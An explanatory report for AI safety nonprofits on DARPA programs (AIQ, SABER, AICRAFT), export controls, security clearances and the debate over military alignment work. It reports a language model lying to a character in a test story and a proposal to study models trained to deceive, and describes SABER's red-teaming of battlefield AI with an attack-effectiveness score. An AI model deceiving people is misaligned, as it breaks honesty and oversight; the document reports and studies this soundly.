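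The software company Kitware runs AIQ's large-scale tests under a $3.7 million contract. It is building an open-source system called MAGNET, which the 2025 workshop paper *MAGNET* described as still a prototype. A researcher writes a theoretical claim and its assumptions on a structured "evaluation card", and the system runs experiments to test the claim. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), MAGNET will also generate unusually hard test questions, including ones from outside the domains a theory was designed for, which is a sensible way to check whether the theory generalizes.

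In July 2026, several people from AIQ helped organize a workshop on theory and benchmarks at a leading machine learning conference in Seoul. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the workshop accepted more than 100 papers. Patrick Shafto, AIQ's program manager, gave a talk on the first year's progress, including work on using AI to translate the program's theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. These checks can catch mistakes in the mathematics, but they can't show whether the assumptions are true of a real model. DARPA does not appear to have published any scores against the 5 percent target. The first phase should be ending about now, so some may appear soon.

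### AIQ's terms for outside researchers

DARPA expected all the work in AIQ to be unclassified. It did not plan to restrict publication of fundamental research, and it strongly encouraged performers to put their code in public repositories under permissive licenses such as Apache or MIT, which let almost anyone reuse it. Foreign organizations and individuals could take part if they complied with export-control and security rules. DARPA also offered cooperative agreements, and the award behind Helm and colleagues' work appears to be one, judging by its number. (The Pentagon's award numbers include a code for the type of agreement.)

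Openness is not unique to AIQ among DARPA's AI programs. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* lists open-source software among the things DARPA wants from CLARA, its 2026 program on high-assurance AI.

This openness suits most safety nonprofits, which publish their work anyway. It could be awkward for a group that sometimes withholds results because they might help developers build more powerful systems or help attackers misuse AI. AIQ performers, some of which are companies, also sign an agreement to share information with one another.

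The main drawback is that the government has "sole discretion" over what counts as fundamental research. Proposers can only say whether they think their research qualifies and explain why. If DARPA likes a proposal but decides the research isn't fundamental, it can work with the proposer to change the plan so that it qualifies. Otherwise, the proposer must accept restrictions to get the award.

DARPA can treat a prime's research as restricted and its subawardee's as fundamental, or the other way around. A nonprofit working under a defense company could therefore remain free to publish, but the prime has to argue for this in the proposal. The nonprofit should read that part of the proposal before the prime submits it, since problems will be much harder to fix afterwards.

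Before DARPA makes a grant or cooperative agreement for fundamental research, it also assesses the risk of undue foreign influence posed by each of the project's senior and key staff. A foreign researcher can therefore be eligible for AIQ and still cause a delay or a difficult negotiation.

### The 1985 directive

The protection for fundamental research dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open science. In 1982 the Pentagon intervened shortly before an optics conference in San Diego, and researchers withdrew more than 100 papers. Later that year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that universities and open scientific communication were a minor source of the leaks.

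National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Ronald Reagan issued in September 1985, made it national policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was supposed to classify the research rather than impose informal limits on unclassified work. George W. Bush's administration confirmed the policy in 2001.

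DARPA's AIQ call follows the directive closely in defining fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. Whether research qualifies depends on what normally happens to its results, regardless of how abstract the work is.

NSDD-189 is a presidential policy that makes an exception for restrictions in federal statutes, including the export-control laws. It also doesn't stop a researcher from agreeing to a restriction in a contract. Pentagon guidance from 2010 treats basic research (6.1) as fundamental whoever does it, but applied research (6.2) only when a university does it on campus, with rare exceptions. DARPA can still decide that a nonprofit's applied research is fundamental, but the nonprofit shouldn't assume that it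 will.

### Two export-control rulebooks

Two sets of regulations cover most exports of sensitive technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to weapons, other military items and the technical data needed to make or use them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology, along with some less sensitive military items. Willful violations of either can bring up to 20 years in prison.

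If an American organization shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, usually called a "deemed export". A conversation, a screen share or access to a code repository can be enough. People on work or student visas count as foreign nationals for this purpose, but permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status don't. Under the EAR, the person's country is the one where they most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency. Under ITAR, every country where they hold or have ever held citizenship counts, so a researcher who left China as a child and became Canadian may still count as Chinese.

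Most AI safety research avoids export controls because both sets of rules exempt published information. The rules generally don't cover a paper on a public website or code that anyone can download, no matter who reads it.

Unpublished work is harder, and the EAR and ITAR treat it differently. The EAR exempts technology and software that come out of fundamental research at any kind of organization, as long as the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. ITAR's exemption covers fundamental research only at accredited American institutions of higher learning, which excludes independent nonprofits. If a project moves into technical data about weapons, a university may have a protection that its nonprofit partner lacks.

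The EAR exemption covers the results of research but not the inputs, so a nonprofit can't show a foreign employee a defense company's controlled software just because it plans to publish a paper about it. The exemption still applies if a sponsor checks that a paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own confidential information, or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. It no longer applies if the researchers accept a broader restriction or decide to keep the work private. A safety group that withholds a result because it is dangerous may therefore bring that result under export control.

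A nonprofit that loses the exemption may not need a license, but someone has to check whether the technology is on the government's control list and, if it is, whether the entry requires a license for the employee's country. Ordinary software for testing language models is probably not on the list, in which case the nonprofit can usually share it with foreign staff. Tools for breaking into computer systems and software for military equipment need much more care.

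### Model weights after November 2026

For a while, it looked as if some trained models would have their own export control. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly covered advanced chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the rule also added an entry for model weights, 4E091, to the control list. The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. As the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained, it excluded any model with openly available weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

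In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. But the rule remained on the books, and the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. The uncertainty lasted until November 19, 2026, when a new rule on chips and data centers took effect. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the old rule's regulations and said that the government had never enforced them.

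The rescission probably also removed the entry for weights, although the new rule's summary doesn't mention them. If so, weights are now subject to the same general rules as other technology. Openly published weights are outside the EAR. Private weights may be subject to it, and restrictions on certain recipients and military uses still apply. Weights trained for a weapons system could fall under ITAR. The new rule is interim and open for public comment until January 2027, so the details may change.

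Congress or a later administration could also decide to control weights again. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. For now, most safety nonprofits have more reason to worry about the terms of their own contracts than about controls on weights.

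### A foreign researcher and a publication-review clause

Suppose a California nonprofit with 12 staff, one of them an Indian citizen on an H-1B work visa, joins a DARPA program as a subawardee of a defense company. Its job is to predict when language models will fail at long tasks. DARPA agrees that the work is fundamental research. The nonprofit uses open models, plans to publish everything, and gives the Indian researcher full access. Because the results are free for publication, the EAR does not apply to them, and nobody needs a license.

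In the second year, the prime contractor wants to try the method on a planning tool for military drones. It sends the nonprofit a revised agreement that requires the government's written approval before anyone releases results. A busy director might take this for a minor administrative change and sign it.

The nonprofit's published papers and code would not be affected. But its researchers would no longer be free to publish new results, so the new work would lose the EAR exemption and the nonprofit would have to review it piece by piece. The general method for predicting failures would probably not need a license, but details of how the drone tool works might. If those details are technical data under ITAR, the Indian researcher couldn't see them without the State Department's permission, and even access to a shared folder containing them could be a violation. The contract might also bar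 foreign nationals from the work, even if the export rules would allow them to take part.

Employers who apply for an H-1B visa must also certify whether they need an export license to share technology with the worker. An answer that was correct when the project was open may be wrong for the new work, so the nonprofit should talk to an export lawyer before giving the researcher any of the new material.

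The nonprofit could refuse the clause, ask for a narrower review that protects only the prime's confidential information, or apply for a license and wait. The best solution is probably to divide the work. The nonprofit would continue its research on open models under the old terms and publish its code, and the prime would apply that code to the drone tool with its own staff. The nonprofit would lose some of the money and learn less about how well its method works in practice.

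The worst response would be to remove everyone who isn't a US citizen from the project. That would exclude permanent residents and refugees, whom the export rules treat like citizens, and the Justice Department has penalized employers for doing this. If the nonprofit removes only the researcher on the visa, it may still lose the person who knows the method best, and the rest of the 12-person team will notice.

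These issues are easier to deal with before signing, so the nonprofit should ask then for a written statement that its part of the work is fundamental research, and for a term that lets it leave the project if its part stops being fundamental research. A large prime contractor may resist the exit term, but the nonprofit will at least learn from its answer how likely that change is.

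## SABER: battlefield red-teaming and the limits of secret work

SABER pays researchers to attack AI-enabled military vehicles and drones to find out how well they would withstand an enemy. Some of the work is secret, and performers need DARPA's permission to publish anything about it. An AIQ researcher can argue that a project is fundamental research and should stay open, but DARPA ruled out this argument in advance for SABER. A safety nonprofit without security clearances could not have led a SABER project, and even a small part in one would have changed how its staff work together.

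### Two exercises in two years

Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate the system. Most demonstrations since have been in laboratories or simulations, where the attacker controls the data and often has a copy of the model. An enemy on a battlefield may have neither advantage, and also has to cope with weather, distance and moving targets. DARPA's web page for the program, *SABER*, describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), treats the laboratory results as an upper bound that attacks may not reach in practice.

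The Pentagon has well-established ways of testing its equipment against hackers, but it has nothing comparable for AI. One of those ways is to use red teams, which play the enemy and attack a system to find its weaknesses. DARPA wants SABER to build a red team for AI that can serve as a model for others, and to try it out on ground vehicles and drones that the armed services could deploy within one to three years.

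The call came out on March 12, 2025, and described a single 24-month phase, with four months of preparation, two nine-month exercises, and two final months for packaging the results. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow down an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make helicopter-style drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise has four week-long field events. The red team uses only existing tools at the first event, to set a baseline, and uses the performers' new tools at the other three.

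Outside researchers fill only some of the roles. Several organizations develop ways to attack the AI, and one combines them into a toolkit. Existing military research projects supply the vehicles and drones. A government team, which may include people from FFRDCs, UARCs and national laboratories, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures their effect. Because this team scores attacks that it has helped develop and deliver, its evaluation is a weaker check than TrojAI's, where the people who ran the tests had no stake in any detector's success.

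SABER covers models that interpret sensor data, for example by recognizing objects, but not generative AI. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a list of answers to bidders, says that experience red-teaming language models has only "some relevance". That is the experience safety nonprofits are most likely to have, so many would have been weak candidates even without the security rules.

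The publicly known performers are companies. BAE Systems won its contract in February 2026. Kitware (2026), which also runs AIQ's large-scale tests, announced a two-year award that May. Its team includes another company, Scientific Systems. DARPA had told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025, so the program seems to have begun a few months late. If it started in February, the ground-vehicle exercise is probably under way now.

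### What a prime had to show

DARPA expected some of the work to be unclassified, some to involve CUI and some to be SECRET. SECRET is the middle of the three main US classification levels, above Confidential and below Top Secret. An organization that wanted to lead a project had to meet these conditions:

- It was a US organization that could receive, process and store SECRET information.
- At least three of its key managers were US citizens with final SECRET clearances, and enough of its technical staff had clearances too.
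- It had a plan for enough of the team's sites to have a SECRET facility clearance, with approved storage, within 90 days of the award.
- It could get the government to accredit a computer system for SECRET work within 90 days of the award.

A personnel clearance is the government's decision that it can trust someone with secrets. Investigators look at the person's finances, foreign contacts, criminal record and drug use, among other things. A "final" clearance is one granted after the investigation is complete. The government sometimes grants an interim clearance before then, but that would not have met SABER's minimum. People cannot apply on their own, because an employer or agency has to sponsor them.

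The key managers are the people who run the organization or its security. They normally include the most senior executive, the security officer and the official who watches for insider threats. In a small company one person can do two of these jobs, but SABER required at least three people. DARPA also wanted the principal investigator, the scientist in charge, to be a US citizen with a clearance.

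A facility clearance is a similar decision about an organization. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which does most of the Pentagon's security vetting, examines the organization's leadership, ownership and record. A nonprofit can't apply for a clearance itself, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it and show that it needs access to classified information. A newcomer may therefore need a clearance to win the classified work that would qualify it for one. Storing classified material requires separate approval and usually a government-approved container in a room with controlled access.

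DCSA accredits a computer system by checking its security and authorizing it for secret work. An accredited system has to stay off the public internet, so AI researchers who normally rent cloud processors and download new software every day would need separate machines with enough computing power, and someone to maintain them under DCSA's rules.

The 90-day allowances could help a cleared organization add a site or a computer, but they were little use to one starting from nothing. The call required the prime to be able to handle SECRET material, and DARPA told bidders that the winner would need to be able to store it before the award. One bidder pointed out that approval of a new secure facility could take more than six months from the start of a program. DARPA responded only by telling bidders to request its classification guide.

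DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). Nonprofits have no shareholders, but the government's questionnaire also asks about foreign board members, debts, contracts and income. An organization has to declare any foreign source that provides 5 percent or more of its revenue. A safety nonprofit with a large grant from a British foundation, or a Canadian on its board, would have to explain those ties. They don't automatically disqualify it, because DCSA may accept a formal arrangement that keeps the foreign party away from secrets and from decisions about classified contracts. But anyone who wanted to send DARPA a classified proposal had to settle such matters first, and the original deadline was only eight weeks after the call came out. In April, DARPA extended it by two weeks.

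### CUI and the cybersecurity levels

The law or the government requires holders of controlled unclassified information (CUI) to protect it, even though it is not secret. Technical details of a military drone are a typical example. People don't normally need a clearance to see CUI, but their employer must keep it on computers that meet the Pentagon's security standard.

In SABER, this mattered before bidders began writing their proposals. The classification guide, which sets out which facts about the program are secret, was itself CUI. To get a copy, an organization had to send DARPA its cybersecurity score or certification by March 31, 19 days after the call came out. A prime could share the guide with its partners only after checking that their computers met the standard. A nonprofit without a score or certification couldn't find out in detail which parts of the work would be secret, so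 it couldn't estimate how many of its staff could take part.

The standard is NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 requirements on matters such as passwords, encryption, access records and staff training. An organization that meets them all scores 110. Each missed requirement subtracts up to five points, so the score can be negative.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's system for checking that contractors follow the rules. It has three levels:

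| Level | What it protects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information that isn't public | 15 basic precautions |
| 2 | CUI | All 110 requirements |
| 3 | CUI that the most capable attackers are likely to want | The 110 plus 24 more, with a government inspection |

Many contractors that handle CUI would have needed Level 2 certification from an independent assessor starting November 10, 2026. The Pentagon suspended this plan in July after complaints that it would cost small businesses too much. More than half of the roughly 1,100 organizations that later commented supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Some also complained that officials mark CUI inconsistently. A careless label can force a small organization to move ordinary work onto its protected computers. A task force has since outlined short-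 and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

Alspach (2026), in *CMMC*, stresses that contractors must still protect CUI during the pause and that the Pentagon can still require them to assess themselves. A nonprofit therefore saves the assessor's fee for now but still has to build and run a secure system. If its director signs an inaccurate self-assessment, the Justice Department can sue for fraud.

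### A nonprofit with an international staff

A hypothetical nonprofit has 15 staff, none with a clearance. Eight are US citizens, three are permanent residents and four have work visas. The call excluded "non-U.S." individuals as well as organizations, but DARPA made a limited exception for permanent residents in its answers to bidders. The table shows what each group could have done on a SABER project.

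| Staff member | Unclassified research | Work with CUI | SECRET work and field events | Lead scientist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen with a SECRET clearance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US citizen without a clearance | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Permanent resident | Yes, in some roles | No | No | No |
| Visa holder | No | No | No | No |

Export-control law treats permanent residents like citizens, but SABER is stricter, so a green card would not have solved the problem. If the nonprofit's director were one of the seven non-citizens, the nonprofit would have to put a citizen in charge to get a facility clearance.

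This nonprofit could not have led a SABER project in 2025. It might have joined one as a subcontractor, since DARPA expected that researchers could do "a good amount" of the work in unclassified settings between the field events. DARPA told bidders that a subcontractor could be part of several prime contractors' proposals but receive work under only one. Joining several proposals would have improved the nonprofit's chances.

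If one of these primes won, the nonprofit would have needed a plan to keep its non-citizens away from classified material, and in practice from CUI too. For an organization of 15 people who share one code repository and a few chat channels, this would mean separate accounts, folders and meetings. A permanent resident might invent a method and never learn how well it worked, because the field test results would be secret. Citizens couldn't attend the test either until they had clearances. Anyone who got one would have to protect those secrets even after the project and the job ended, which could be awkward for a researcher who later wanted to write about military AI.

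DARPA has good reasons for some of these rules, since a list of a drone's weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy. The rules suit organizations that regularly do classified work and can spread the cost of security over many contracts. A donor-funded group would have to set up the same security system for one project, on a program whose budget DARPA told bidders was limited.

### A score that rises with the damage

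DARPA measures SABER's progress by the AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE) score:

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the share of normal performance that a system keeps under attack. If a vehicle normally averages 10 miles an hour and the red team slows it to 6, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The θs weight each quantity by importance, and DARPA can change them between the two exercises.

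Suppose that each weight is one third and that T and C are both 0.5. An attack that leaves the vehicle with 90 percent of its performance scores 1.58. One that leaves it with 60 percent scores 1.88, 19 percent higher. DARPA's targets for each exercise are scores 10 percent above the baseline by the third month, 20 percent by the sixth and 40 percent by the ninth. If the baseline is 1.58 and time and cost stay the same, the red team must cut the vehicle's performance to about 36 percent to reach the last target. Alternatively, it could do no extra damage and reduce T and C to about 0.23 each.

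Under this formula, if the vehicle's developers fixed a weakness between two events, P would rise and the red team's score would fall, even though the Army would have a better vehicle. This scoring is reasonable for a red team, whose job is to find problems for others to fix. But someone choosing a weapon to use against another country's vehicles would also want the most damage for the least time and money, and could use the ARTE score unchanged. SABER is therefore a clear case of dual-use research, which can serve protective or civilian purposes as well as harmful or military ones.

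### Testing or building weapons?

Defenders of SABER can argue that a test with weak attackers makes an AI system look more secure than it is. An enemy will look for attacks that are cheap, quick and damaging, so testers need to know how much damage such attacks can do. "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure and resilient", program manager Nathaniel Bastian says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Safety researchers make a similar argument for red-teaming language models. There is also a humanitarian case, because a drone that an enemy can fool might attack the wrong people, and a bad enough test result could persuade the Pentagon to delay the drone.

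DARPA has another motive. In the call, it worries that earlier research on the weaknesses of AI "may reduce DoD willingness to adopt AI-based solutions". If SABER succeeds, the armed services will probably use more AI on the battlefield and understand it better. A nonprofit that opposes autonomous weapons could accept everything DARPA says about testing and still have a good reason not to take part.

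The best evidence that SABER builds weapons comes from DARPA's answers to bidders. When one asked whether DARPA wanted defenses as well as attacks, it replied that it wanted to assess vulnerabilities but was "not interested in defense". The red team will share what it learns with the developers of the test vehicles, but making those vehicles more robust is outside the program's scope. Attacking an adversary's AI-enabled drones is "certainly within scope". DARPA expects to pass the results to the Pentagon's operational testing office and an Army office for simulation and training, which fits the stated purpose. But it also names US Cyber Command, which conducts offensive operations as well as defending military networks.

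DARPA asked for attacks "generic" enough to work on a variety of systems, which makes them easier to reuse, although a tool that works against an American vehicle won't necessarily work against a Chinese or Russian one. It also put operational effectiveness ahead of provable guarantees, the reverse of AIQ's emphasis. A performer should assume that the military could use its tools against an adversary. Some people at a safety nonprofit would have no objection, especially if the targets were drones attacking a city, while others would resign over it, so the organization should find out how its staff feel before it bids.

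Security researchers often justify developing attacks by publishing them, so that everyone with the same weakness can fix it. SABER's performers can't count on being able to publish, because DARPA must approve every publication. When university subcontractors asked about open research, DARPA told them the same rule applied. A company that makes delivery drones or self-driving cars may therefore never hear about a flaw its products share with a military vehicle. Safety groups also withhold dangerous findings at times, and they would probably agree that nobody should publish instructions for disabling a drone. But a nonprofit that keeps its own result private can still warn an affected company or decide to publish later, whereas a SABER performer would have to ask DARPA first.

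Researchers can also face pressure to restrict their findings without a contract. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a December Reuters story carried by Geo News, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency, which was considering requiring security clearances for such work. A joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026) did not mention a pause, but said the two companies had restricted access to the weaknesses they had found and were not publishing their methods.

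## AICRAFT: a DARPA-funded project recruits on an alignment forum

In March 2026, AE Studio, a machine learning consultancy, advertised a DARPA project called AICRAFT on LessWrong, an online forum where many researchers discuss their work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). AICRAFT would lend a team of engineers to each of six researchers for two weeks to test an idea. Applicants needed only a 500-word abstract and less than ten minutes, while SABER's bidders needed managers with security clearances and secure computers. AICRAFT is an easy way for a safety researcher to try working with DARPA, but it brings almost no money to the researcher's employer. The offer also started an argument about whether alignment researchers should help the military.

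### Two weeks of engineering for each idea

AICRAFT stands for Artificial Intelligence Control Research Amplification & Framework for Talent. DARPA funded it as a "seedling", a small award to test whether an idea deserves a bigger program. AE Studio's theory was that alignment researchers have more ideas than they can test, because they spend their time running experiments or managing the people who do. The United States has many more machine learning engineers than alignment specialists, so the field could test more ideas if one specialist could direct a team of ordinary engineers with very little effort. AE Studio had already worked this way with researchers who gave its staff as little as 45 minutes a week.

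In AICRAFT, each researcher would spend about two hours a week on planning, answering the engineers' questions and watching demonstrations. AE Studio would supply more than 60 hours of work, cloud computing and access to leading commercial models. At the end, the researcher would get a report on the results and $1,000 for about four hours' work. The company would recommend the most promising projects to DARPA for a three-month extension. Applications closed on March 27, and AE Studio promised decisions by late April.

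One of AE Studio's own experiments illustrates what a quick test can establish. Mike Vaiana, the company researcher who posted the offer, has explained it elsewhere on the forum. The team gave a language model pairs of short prompts about stealing an object, one about the model itself and the other about someone called Bob, and trained it to process the two more similarly. They then put the model in a story where it could mislead Bob, a burglar, about which room held the valuable object. It lied much less often than before the training. Vaiana called this early work, meant to find out whether the method worked at all and was worth pursuing. The team had not compared the method with ordinary training on honest answers, and Vaiana agreed that they had not shown it would carry over reliably to other behavior. Two weeks of engineering is unlikely to produce stronger evidence than this, but it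 could keep someone from working for a year on a bad idea.

### No published results

AE Studio does not appear to have announced whom it chose, what they found or whether DARPA extended any of the projects. If the company started in early May and ran the six trials one after another, the trials would have ended in late July, and a three-month extension would have ended in late October. In late November, AE Studio's long web page about its alignment research listed its collaborators, press coverage and government credentials but did not mention AICRAFT. In a recruitment notice, *Alignment Scientist Engineer*, the company said it was "running a DARPA seedling on alignment and control", so the project probably went ahead.

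Most two-week tests of risky ideas produce nothing worth publishing, and some of the researchers may be writing papers, so the lack of public results doesn't mean that the trials failed. But AE Studio told applicants that success could persuade the government to invest in alignment on a scale that private donors can't match, and outsiders can't judge that case until they see results.

### What a nonprofit would get

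A researcher employed elsewhere could join AICRAFT by signing a subcontractor agreement with AE Studio, which expected most institutions to treat the work as outside consulting. *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, another AE Studio job advertisement, describes the company as a 160-person consultancy that uses its profits to fund alignment research. A safety nonprofit whose employee joined AICRAFT would therefore be dealing with a for-profit prime contractor.

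The six stipends total $6,000, or $250 an hour, which is decent pay for an individual but would make no difference to a nonprofit's budget even if the employer kept the money. The engineering is worth more. Sixty hours at $150 an hour, for example, would cost $9,000, and the nonprofit would not have to recruit or manage anyone. AE Studio also handles DARPA's paperwork, but the nonprofit gains no experience of federal contracting and no relationship with a program manager that might help it win its own award. A three-month extension would be more valuable, but AE Studio did not say what it would pay the researcher or the employer.

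AE Studio also founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, which lists the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among its funders and says it engages actively with DARPA. But the consultancy itself runs AICRAFT, which suggests that it can be more convenient to hold a DARPA award through a company, even for people who have a nonprofit available.

### Questions about ownership and judging

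One reader on LessWrong asked what would happen to the code and data. This matters because a new training method, or a way of choosing data that keeps a model from learning something harmful, is worth much more than a report describing it. The reader also asked who would own the results (AE Studio, the researcher or the government) and what approval the researcher would need to publish them. These were the most important questions for anyone with an employer, and Vaiana does not seem to have answered them publicly.

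Vaiana said that the project was basic research, which usually makes publication easier but doesn't determine who owns the code. The researcher's employer may already own the idea under an employment contract, and AE Studio could build on it in its own alignment research. A nonprofit should get the terms in writing before its employee explains an unpublished idea to AE Studio's engineers.

Another reader asked who would judge the proposals, who would decide whether to expand the program, and which existing paper would have been good enough to win a place. The answers would show what the funder thinks the problem is. A judge who wants today's language models to be more reliable will choose different projects from one who worries about superhuman AI programmers building their own successors, or one who wants to replace language models with something easier to align.

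Vaiana answered that AE Studio was judging the proposals, but did not want to be "too concrete" about the criteria. The company wanted a wide variety of ideas that could have a large effect on alignment and that nobody else would test. Vaiana gave no example of a competitive paper and did not say who at DARPA would decide the program's future. This vagueness may have encouraged unusual proposals, but it left applicants unsure what DARPA wanted.

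### Was this DARPA's first contact with alignment researchers?

AE Studio described AICRAFT as the first direct engagement between DARPA and the alignment research community. It qualified the claim with "to our knowledge" in the post's opening summary but not later in the post.

The claim is too broad. In January 2026, two months before the offer, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies as part of a joint effort with two civilian bodies (DARPA, 2026). The effort covers interpretability, robustness and AI control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned). These are standard subjects in alignment research, and several leading AI companies have teams working on them, although members of those teams may not have attended the workshop. Alignment researchers could also have applied to AIQ in 2024.

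More plausibly, AICRAFT may be the first DARPA-funded project to recruit people specifically as alignment researchers, on a forum they already use. But "direct" is a generous description, since AE Studio chose the participants, employed the engineers and decided which results to recommend to DARPA.

### The argument in the comments

Mordechai Rorvig, a science journalist who used to write for *Quanta Magazine*, objected that the offer did not belong on an AI safety forum. In Rorvig's view, militaries are the worst possible actors when it comes to misuse, because they want some of their AI to be dangerous. Aligning a system with a military makes it better at carrying out the military's wishes without making the people it is used against any safer. Rorvig compared the post to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference for help with cleaner drilling, and criticized it for ignoring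 American military action in Iran and Venezuela. Rorvig also argued that an AI system needs firm moral principles, including a commitment to peace and lawful behavior.

Vaiana sympathized, and recalled once refusing to take part in an experiment on a living fly because it might have been suffering. But AICRAFT was basic research, in the same category as work funded by the National Science Foundation, and DARPA funded applied work separately. Vaiana argued that even someone who shared all of Rorvig's values would have no reason to stop this project unless they also wanted to stop basic alignment research everywhere.

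Another commenter defended the project, arguing that the Pentagon will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help. If they refuse, the commenter said, it will use whatever methods the remaining people can produce, and its systems will be less well aligned. The commenter added that the Pentagon has money and a strong reason to solve alignment, because it can't deploy systems that pursue hidden goals or behave unpredictably in new situations. The commenter dismissed Rorvig's call for moral principles as a wish with no technical method behind it, and accused Rorvig of caring more about avoiding complicity than about preventing a catastrophe.

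The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Rorvig has written elsewhere that narrow alignment is "necessary but not sufficient" for safety, so Rorvig would presumably also worry about an AI weapon that disobeys its operators. They disagree about what refusing would achieve, whether alignment research makes military AI more likely, and whether taking part can be wrong even if it does some good.

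### Would refusing change what gets built?

One researcher's refusal would almost certainly change nothing, because AE Studio would give the place to someone else. Larger refusals have had mixed results. In 2018, after employee protests, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Rorvig cites Maven as a precedent for employees taking a stand, but admits that the industry has continued to move toward military work.

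The government can sometimes replace a reluctant company quickly. Early in 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War had a public dispute. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the dispute partly to different views on how to handle reliability and alignment in military AI. Anthropic's chief executive published a statement about the talks on February 26, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department two days later.

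Alignment researchers are harder to replace than a supplier of language models, and AICRAFT is designed on the assumption that they are scarce. A widespread boycott could therefore affect military AI, but both its defenders and its critics should be careful about predicting how. A boycott would delay deployment, as opponents of military AI want, if the Pentagon really can't deploy unpredictable systems, but it would make those systems more dangerous if the Pentagon will deploy them anyway. The commenter who defended AICRAFT relied on the claims that the military will go ahead regardless and that it can't do without reliable systems, though each claim weakens the other.

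The evidence suggests that the Pentagon will often go ahead. The Department of War (2026) told its senior leaders in its January AI strategy that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It wants to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove "blockers" to rapid use.

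Accidents with older weapons show why this is worrying. CNAS recalls that a software timing error stopped a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi missile in 1991, and 28 American soldiers died. In 2003, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Such accidents led to decades of investment in testing. The military does care about reliability, but it sometimes learns what it needs only after people have died.

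This supports the argument that a boycott could do harm. It also weakens AE Studio's pitch that military requirements would create well-funded demand for alignment, because a department that has told its leaders to tolerate imperfect alignment may not pay much to improve it.

### Does alignment research help the military use AI?

AE Studio's leaders have argued publicly that alignment research makes AI more capable. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, Rosenblatt (2025), the company's chief executive, pointed out that AI companies widely train their models with human feedback, a technique first developed for alignment, because it makes the models work better. Rosenblatt wanted DARPA-style funding for neglected ideas. In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) went further, arguing that whoever solves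 alignment will build more capable systems and win the race with China. They wanted AI that the Pentagon could reliably steer toward "American strategic objectives".

In June 2026, Vaiana shared *Announcing the Next Phase of AI Forge*, a notice about DARPA's joint effort with the civilian bodies, and called it a crucial step toward getting alignment research into "government and military applications". This is consistent with the claim that AICRAFT is basic research, because "basic" describes how far the work is from use. But the company hopes such work will eventually help the military, so the label does little to answer someone who objects to military use.

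CNAS explains how the research could lead to more military AI. Agencies now limit what AI systems can see and do, for example by keeping them away from command systems or the open internet. As models become more capable, agencies will have more to gain from lifting these limits, and their decision will depend increasingly on whether they trust the models. Better alignment would therefore lead agencies to give AI more authority in military operations, and would probably also reduce its mistakes. CNAS thinks the country needs this and recommends that DARPA and IARPA fund alignment research that companies neglect. As with SABER, an opponent of military AI could see the prospect of wider military use as a reason not to take part.

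The Pentagon can use published alignment research no matter who paid for it. A method developed with a foundation's money could end up in a drone as easily as one developed with DARPA's. If Rorvig's objection is only that the work might help a military, it also applies to much of what safety nonprofits already publish.

DARPA's funding matters more if it changes which problems people study. Companies usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which CNAS notes may not suit national security. The military sometimes needs a system to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or help use force, but only when someone has authorized it. Studying whether a model trained to deceive for one purpose also deceives for others would be valuable safety research, but it could also produce a model that is better at deceiving. AE Studio's call was open to almost any alignment idea, and nothing in it suggests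 that DARPA steered researchers toward this problem.

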